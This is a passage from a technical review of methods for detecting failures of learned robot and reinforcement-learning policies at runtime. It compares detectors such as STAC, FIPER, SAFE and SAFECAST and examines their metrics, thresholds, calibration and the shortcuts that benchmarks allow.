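The later study by Mittag and colleagues no longer depends on a single policy. Their own detector, ACTI, had the highest average AUROC of 15 detectors, at 0.958 compared with 0.917 for PEDM. Its FPR95 was 0.128, compared with 0.220 for PEDM. Without its backward model, ACTI had a similar AUROC and raised alarms slightly faster, so they recommend this simpler version.

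The higher score is only weak evidence that ACTI is better at predicting failure, because the labels again mark change and most of the anomalies are post-hoc.

The delays also raise a question about what counts as a correct alarm. PEDM took an average of 12.5 steps to raise an alarm in the later evaluation, compared with 272 in *OOD-RL-Bench*. The environments and anomalies differ, but so does the threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* set it at PEDM's highest score on held-out normal data, while the later evaluation set it at the 95th percentile of normal scores, which produces an alarm on about 5% of normal steps.

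The delay ends at the first alarm after the fault begins, even if the fault did not cause it. A program that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would take about 20 steps on average. ACTI did better, at 11.1 steps, but some of its alarms probably came by chance. The comparison is rough because real detectors' false alarms tend to cluster, which leaves longer gaps between clusters. These gaps may be why Mahalanobis distance, at the same alarm rate, took 53 steps.

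### What the scores do establish

A high AUROC on shift labels does give some information about failures. Let A be that AUROC and h the share of positive steps that come from episodes the policy handled. Handled steps can contribute at most h to A, so

AUROC(failed against normal) ≥ (A − h) / (1 − h).

Haider and colleagues' results show roughly how useful this bound is, if we count a delivery as success and assume episodes of equal length. For PEDM on the large box, A is 0.99 and h is 0.14, so the AUROC for failed against normal episodes is at least 0.99. The same calculation gives at least 0.96 for the moving box and 0.95 for the sphere. PEDM therefore separated steps in failed deliveries from normal operation very well under these three changes, but it also flagged nearly every changed episode without a critical event.

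For the heavy box, A is 0.78 and h is 0.82, so the bound is below zero. The AUROC is compatible with any ranking of the 18 failures, even one that puts them all below normal operation. In general, the bound is informative only when the policy fails often.

The benchmarks also measure how often detectors raise false alarms under normal conditions, which matters whichever labels the researchers use. Danesh and Fern found alarms on roughly 7% to 20% of normal steps and called such rates too high for practical use. Better detection of changes would not make up for interrupting a working robot that often.

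Comparing detectors on different kinds of change can also help engineers choose one. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, simple statistics over recent readings were enough to detect noisy or missing sensor data almost immediately, while PEDM ranked most changes in dynamics better. A technician who wants to find a faulty sensor before it affects the robot could use the simple statistics, even though the test recorded no failures.

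For the live faults, tests that researchers have already designed could also measure the policy's return under each fault, because Mittag and colleagues' trajectory format stores the reward at every step. With a stated threshold for failure, those returns would give h, the share of faulted episodes that the policy handles. PEDM's AUROC of 0.927 on scaled dynamics would imply an AUROC of at least 0.85 for distinguishing failed steps from normal ones if the policy handled half of the episodes, but only at least 0.27 if it handled nine in ten.

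## Robot policy tests that label episodes by failure

Many robot policies are neural networks trained to imitate recorded human demonstrations. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) note in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that this training defines no reward. Researchers have no return to measure when conditions change, so they record whether the robot completed the task.

Shift labels are also a poor fit for vision-language-action policies, because people often give these policies new instructions and new objects. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) puts their success rate on unseen tasks at 30% to 60%. A detector that raised an alarm on every new task would interrupt all those successes. Labelling an episode by its outcome is also easy, since a person only has to check, for example, whether the knife ended up on the plate, and doesn't have to find the step where things went wrong.

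### How researchers run the test

The tests mostly follow the procedure described earlier. Researchers set the threshold on successful episodes from normal conditions, typically 50 for a simulated task and 10 for a real robot, and fit some detectors' scores to the same episodes. They then run the frozen policy again under normal and changed conditions and report the share of failures that raised an alarm, the share of successes that raised none, and how early the alarms came.

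To guarantee that at most a share α of normal successes will raise an alarm, conformal calibration needs at least 1/α − 1 successful episodes. Ten episodes therefore cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%. Some of the real-robot tests below aimed for 5% or less.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) proposes timestep-wise accuracy, which combines correctness and earliness in one number. A correct alarm at step t of an episode with time limit T counts as 1 − t/T instead of 1. The measure averages these values over all failed episodes, computes the fraction of successful episodes with no alarm, and takes the mean of the two. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that flags every episode at the first step.

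### Unfamiliar boxes that the robots could still close

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* directly compares detecting change with detecting failure. Two mobile robots that had learned to close a box together succeeded in 91% of normal episodes. When the researchers changed the box's size and proportions, the success rate fell to 41%.

Some of the detectors use features from an image network such as CLIP to measure how far the camera images are from those of successful episodes. Another, called STAC, checks whether the policy's plans are consistent over time. The policy plans several actions ahead, carries out the first few and plans again, so successive plans overlap. STAC samples many plans each time, measures how much the distribution of the overlapping actions has changed, and adds up these changes over the episode.

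| Detector | Normal successes flagged | Changed successes flagged | Changed failures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the policy's own image features | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance in CLIP features | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| STAC | 6% | 7% | 99% |

The two distance detectors flagged every episode with an unfamiliar box, whether or not the robots closed it. Under shift labels, all of these flags would have counted as correct. The success rates imply that CLIP flagged all the changed episodes and STAC about 61% of them, while each flagged about 14% of the normal ones. Balanced accuracy on shift labels would therefore be about 0.93 for CLIP and 0.73 for STAC. On failure labels, among the changed episodes, it is 0.50 for CLIP and 0.96 for STAC.

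STAC misses failures in which the policy is consistently wrong, for example when it confidently puts an object in the wrong place. On changes that mainly caused such failures, it caught only 44% of failures. The researchers added a second monitor, a vision-language model that receives a video of the episode so far, a description of the task and the time elapsed, and judges whether the robot is making progress. The combined system, Sentinel, raises an alarm if either monitor does. Sentinel caught 93% of these failures, and the share of successes flagged rose by 7 percentage points.

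GPT-4o, the model used for most tasks, took 14 seconds on average to answer, which may be acceptable for a stalled robot but not for one about to hit something. When given only a single image instead of the video, it classified every episode as a failure.

In a test on a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, Sentinel caught all ten failures and flagged one of ten successes.

### Detectors fitted only to successes

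Xu and colleagues argue that a detector should not need examples of failure. Demonstrations are nearly all successes, and failures are too varied to collect in advance. On one simulated task, placing a square on a peg, the same policy dropped the square early, dropped it late, left it tilted in several ways or never picked it up.

Their framework, FAIL-Detect, gives each step a single score and compares it with a threshold that varies over the episode. The best of the several scores they tried, logpZO, uses a network trained to transform observations from successful episodes into random noise with a standard bell-shaped distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to land far from the centre of that distribution, and the score is the squared distance. The tests on real robots included folding a towel while a person pulled it away, folding one that started out crumpled beside a stray spatula,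 and cleaning up a spill with a green towel after training on white and grey ones. The robot sometimes succeeded under these changes, so needless alarms could be counted as errors.

Xu and colleagues found that FAIL-Detect was faster and more accurate than earlier detectors, including STAC. Römer and colleagues tested both methods on five other tasks and found only a small difference in accuracy. FAIL-Detect's logpZO score had an average balanced accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.68 for STAC. LogpZO, which uses only the policy's observations, caught 55% of failures overall but only 17% on a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block. It also flagged 16% of successes as failures.

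### FIPER requires two warnings

Römer and colleagues designed a detector, FIPER, to distinguish failures from unfamiliar situations that the policy can handle. FIPER raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy is uncertain about what to do.

The observation score uses random network distillation. The designers freeze a network g with random weights and train a second network f to reproduce its outputs on successful episodes. Both networks receive features from the policy's image encoder. The score is ‖f(O) − g(O)‖, where O is the recent observation. It is small for familiar observations and usually larger for unfamiliar ones, because f was not trained to match g on them.

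The action score measures how scattered the policy's plans are. At each decision, FIPER samples between 30 and 256 plans, depending on the task. For each future step, it divides the space around the gripper into cells and counts how many of the planned positions fall into each. If a share p_c falls into cell c, the entropy at that step is

−Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

and the score is the sum over all the steps in the plan.

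Entropy works better than variance here because a competent policy may have several good options. Suppose 32 plans differ only in their sideways position, which is divided into cells 1 cm wide. If half the plans go 10 cm left around an obstacle and half go 10 cm right, the standard deviation is 10 cm but the entropy is only 1 bit. If a policy with no clear plan spreads them evenly over 16 neighbouring cells, the standard deviation is only about 4.6 cm but the entropy is 4 bits.

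FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent decisions, so a brief oddity does not trigger an alarm. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones:

- **Sorting.** A robot arm pushes two blocks into boxes of matching colours. The researchers changed the blocks' dimensions and moved the boxes.
- **Stacking.** An arm has to place a block on a target area. They changed the block sizes and the target's location.
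- **Pushing a T.** The robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. They changed its shape and size.
- **Pretzel.** A real arm folds a rope into a pretzel. They moved the rope or twisted it around its own axis.
- **Chair.** A real mobile robot pushes a chair under a table. The episodes came from the Sentinel experiments, in which the chair started in unusual positions.

The table compares FIPER with a variant that raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. The results are averages over the five tasks, and alarm times are fractions of the time limit.

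| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Simple time-varying | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both scores | Conformal, time-varying | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both scores | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either score | Simple time-varying | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |
| Either score | Conformal, time-varying | 98% | 82% | 0.08 |
| Either score | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

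The first row shows the main result, 91% of failures caught. Requiring both warnings meant missing the other 9%, but it cut the share of successes flagged from 95% to 35%. FIPER's timestep-wise accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.60 for logpZO, the best of the four earlier methods tested.

The first row has no guarantee on false alarms because the simple threshold treats each step separately. With the thresholds that have a guarantee, FIPER caught 59% to 72% of failures. Römer and colleagues suggest using the either-score rule with the constant threshold where a failure could injure someone. This rule catches about as many failures as FIPER, and catches them earlier, but it also flags more than half of the successful episodes.

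FIPER needs no failed episodes for fitting or calibration, but the researchers used them to choose its settings. For every method, they picked the window length and threshold type with the highest timestep-wise accuracy on the test tasks. An engineer with only successful episodes could not do this, so performance on a new robot may be lower.

### How much the second score adds

The averages don't show the large difference between tasks. The next table gives the share of successes flagged when each score is used alone, with its own best settings, and when FIPER requires both.

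| Task | Observation score | Action score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Stacking | 58% | 39% | 38% |
| Pushing a T | 69% | 57% | 56% |
| Pretzel | 33% | 36% | 30% |
| Chair | 39% | 40% | 7% |

On the simulated tasks, FIPER did little better than the action score alone and caught almost the same share of failures. The chair task accounts for about three-quarters of the average improvement over the action score, and its test set contains only 20 episodes.

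The reason is probably that the observation score flagged most successes, so requiring both scores to flag an episode removed few of the action score's false alarms. At least one score flagged 95% of successes, both flagged 35%, and the action score used on its own flagged about 44%, which implies that the observation score flagged roughly 86% or more.

Still, the chair result is relevant to shifts that the robot can handle, because every test episode in the two real tasks took place under changed conditions. FIPER flagged only 7% of the episodes in which the robot succeeded despite an unusual chair position, while each score alone flagged about 40%. A larger test would show whether this difference persists.

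Sentinel raises an alarm when either of its two scores flags an episode, while FIPER requires both, and each rule suits the scores it combines. Under Sentinel's rule, the number of false alarms is at most the sum of those from the two scores, so the rule works when both scores raise few false alarms and catch different failures. FIPER's rule works when each score catches nearly all failures but raises too many false alarms, because the combination misses at most the sum of the failures that each score misses.

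### Learning from failed episodes

Gu and colleagues take the other approach and train their detector, SAFE, on failures as well as successes. SAFE reads the internal features of a vision-language-action policy just before the policy turns them into movements. A small network with one or two layers converts these features into a failure score. Training pushes the score up at every step of a failed episode and down at every step of a successful one.

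SAFE has to work on tasks outside its training data. In simulation, the researchers tested three published policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, on ten long household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and kept three of the tasks out of SAFE's training data. They also tested a version of π0 in a second simulator, SimplerEnv. On a real arm, they recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks and again held out three tasks.

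On the simulated tasks, SAFE's two versions had average AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on familiar tasks and 0.78 and 0.77 on new ones. The best alternative, which compares a step's distance to stored successes with its distance to stored failures, scored 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new ones. On the real arm, no detector exceeded 0.64 on new tasks.

The difference may come from how the policies fail. When π0-FAST failed in LIBERO, its actions usually became unstable and the arm moved into strange positions, whatever the task. Its internal features then fell into one region, which Gu and colleagues call a "failure zone". On the real arm, the tasks were more diverse, and successes and failures separated less clearly. SAFE therefore seems to transfer well to new tasks when the policy fails in a familiar way.

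### A threshold calibrated under other conditions

SAFE sets its threshold using successful episodes from familiar tasks, and on new tasks it raised more false alarms than intended in three of five settings. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *SAFECAST*. They placed distracting objects in the scene or reworded the instruction, ran the policy again, labelled the outcomes and added these episodes to the data. One version of the method uses the added episodes only to train the detector, another uses them only to calibrate the threshold, and the full SAFECAST uses them for both.

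Further tests of the detectors involved changes such as new objects, different lighting and altered starting positions. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over many thresholds.

| Method | Simulated π0 | Simulated OpenVLA | Real π0 | Real π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Changed episodes in calibration only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
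| Changed episodes in training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The second and third methods use the same detector with different thresholds, so comparing them isolates the effect of calibration. With a threshold meant to flag 10% of successes, SAFE's F1 for π0 in simulation was 0.807. The policy failed in 36% of the test episodes and the detector caught nearly all of these failures, so precision must have been about 68%, and the detector must have flagged about 27% of successes. Adding changed episodes to the calibration data raised F1 to 0.880, which corresponds to flagging about 15% of successes, still above the 10% target.

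On the real robot, the same setting had the opposite problem. SAFE's F1 with π0 was 0.169, and about 58% of episodes were failures. These figures imply that the detector caught only about 9% to 16% of the failures, depending on its false-alarm rate. Changing the calibration data raised this range only slightly, to 10–17%, while changing the training data raised it to 29–51%. The main fault was therefore in how the score ranked episodes, which a new threshold cannot change.

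On the real robot with π0, always predicting failure (the first row of the table) had a higher F1 than any of the detectors. It would also make the robot useless, which shows again that F1 favours needless alarms when failures are common. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report the area under the curve of true against false alarms. On this measure, always predicting failure scores zero, and SAFECAST beats SAFE in all four settings. The area covers only the range of thresholds they tried, so it is not comparable with an ordinary AUROC.

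The detectors generally did worse when the researchers also included new lighting, table textures and sentence structures than when they included only distracting objects and simple rewording. The researchers acknowledge that performance may still fall under changes the added episodes do not represent.

### Episodes that fail by running out of time

Failed episodes often run to the time limit, so a detector can identify them from elapsed time alone. In their LIBERO tests, Gu and colleagues prevented this by scoring every episode of a task only up to the length of the shortest one. Jadhav and colleagues later did the same.

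In SimplerEnv and on the real arm, every episode ran for the same fixed time, even after the robot had succeeded. This prevents a detector from scoring well just by tracking elapsed time, but it creates another shortcut, because the later steps show whether the task is already complete. In the real-robot examples, SAFE's score stopped rising once the robot had finished. A high AUROC over the whole episode may therefore partly reflect recognising success after it happens, which is no use as a warning.

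The results fit this explanation. The baseline here is a simplified STAC that samples only one plan at a time. On new tasks, SAFE's simpler version scored 0.14 higher than this baseline in SimplerEnv, but only 0.04 higher with π0 in LIBERO, and slightly lower with π0-FAST. The robots and tasks also differed, so these results don't prove the explanation. Researchers could test it by scoring SimplerEnv only up to the earliest success.

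Scores that accumulate over an episode have a built-in advantage when failures last longer than successes. Römer and colleagues found that accumulation helped most on tasks where failures and successes differed greatly in length, and that the alarms came late. Their sliding window adds up only a limited number of steps, so the score does not keep growing as the episode continues.

Removing the accumulation may lower a detector's accuracy considerably. On the T-pushing task, STAC had a balanced accuracy above 0.90 in the Sentinel experiments. When Römer and colleagues tested it on episodes from the same experiments with a window of 15 decisions, it scored 0.71. They also averaged over several thresholds, so the window may not explain the whole drop. FIPER also scored 0.71 on this task, while a clock alone, as described earlier, scored 0.971. A sliding window does not remove every advantage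 that longer episodes give a detector.

### Few causes of failure

Many of the failures in a test set can share the same cause. In the pretzel task, six of the ten failures came from moving the rope vertically, two from moving it horizontally, and two from twisting it. A detector that recognised only vertical displacement would catch 60% of them. FIPER caught all ten, but even if the failures were independent, the 95% interval for its true detection rate would extend down to 72%.

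A displaced rope is visible from the first image, but a twisted rope looks normal until the robot lays it down and it springs back. Reporting results by cause would show whether a detector can detect both. Sentinel's tests do this coarsely by separating erratic behaviour from lack of progress, which revealed that STAC missed more than half of the lack-of-progress failures.

To avoid repetition in their training data, Rajaprakash and colleagues compared the path of the robot's hand in each changed episode in simulation with the paths in accepted episodes of the same task and outcome. They rejected the changed episode if the paths were too similar. This increases the variety of movements, although episodes with different paths can still fail for the same reason.

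### When the type of failure is new

Xu and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on particular failures may not recognise others. Collecting a wide enough variety of failures can also take a lot of work. They cite an earlier project that needed about 2,000 robot episodes to train a failure classifier, even though the robot reset the scene itself.

The comparison in *SAFE* does not settle whether failure data helps with new kinds of failure. Gu and colleagues held out tasks rather than causes of failure, so the policy could still fail at a new task for a familiar reason. They also gave failure data to logpZO and random network distillation, by fitting one model to successes and another to failures and subtracting the scores. The results do not show how the original versions, which use only successes, would have performed.

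The simplified STAC is a better comparison because it is not trained on failures. In the three settings where it can run, its average AUROC was 0.74 on both familiar and new tasks, while the simpler version of SAFE averaged 0.84 on familiar tasks and 0.80 on new ones. Training on failures thus seems to help even on new tasks, though part of the advantage is limited to the tasks used in training, and the SimplerEnv result may exaggerate SAFE's lead.

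Detectors trained only on successes still catch some types of failure better than others. They catch failures that look unfamiliar or make the policy uncertain or inconsistent. If a policy confidently places a familiar cup on the wrong shelf, the images and the planned movements may both look normal. FIPER is especially prone to missing such failures because it raises an alarm only when both of its scores are high.

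A fair test would group failures by cause, such as slipping, missed grasps and wrong placement. Researchers would train one detector on successes and on failures from every cause except slipping, train another on only those successes, and test both on slips and on successes from the same settings. Repeating this for each cause would show which failures each detector misses. The test would need many episodes, because holding out one cause from the ten pretzel failures would leave as few as two to test on.
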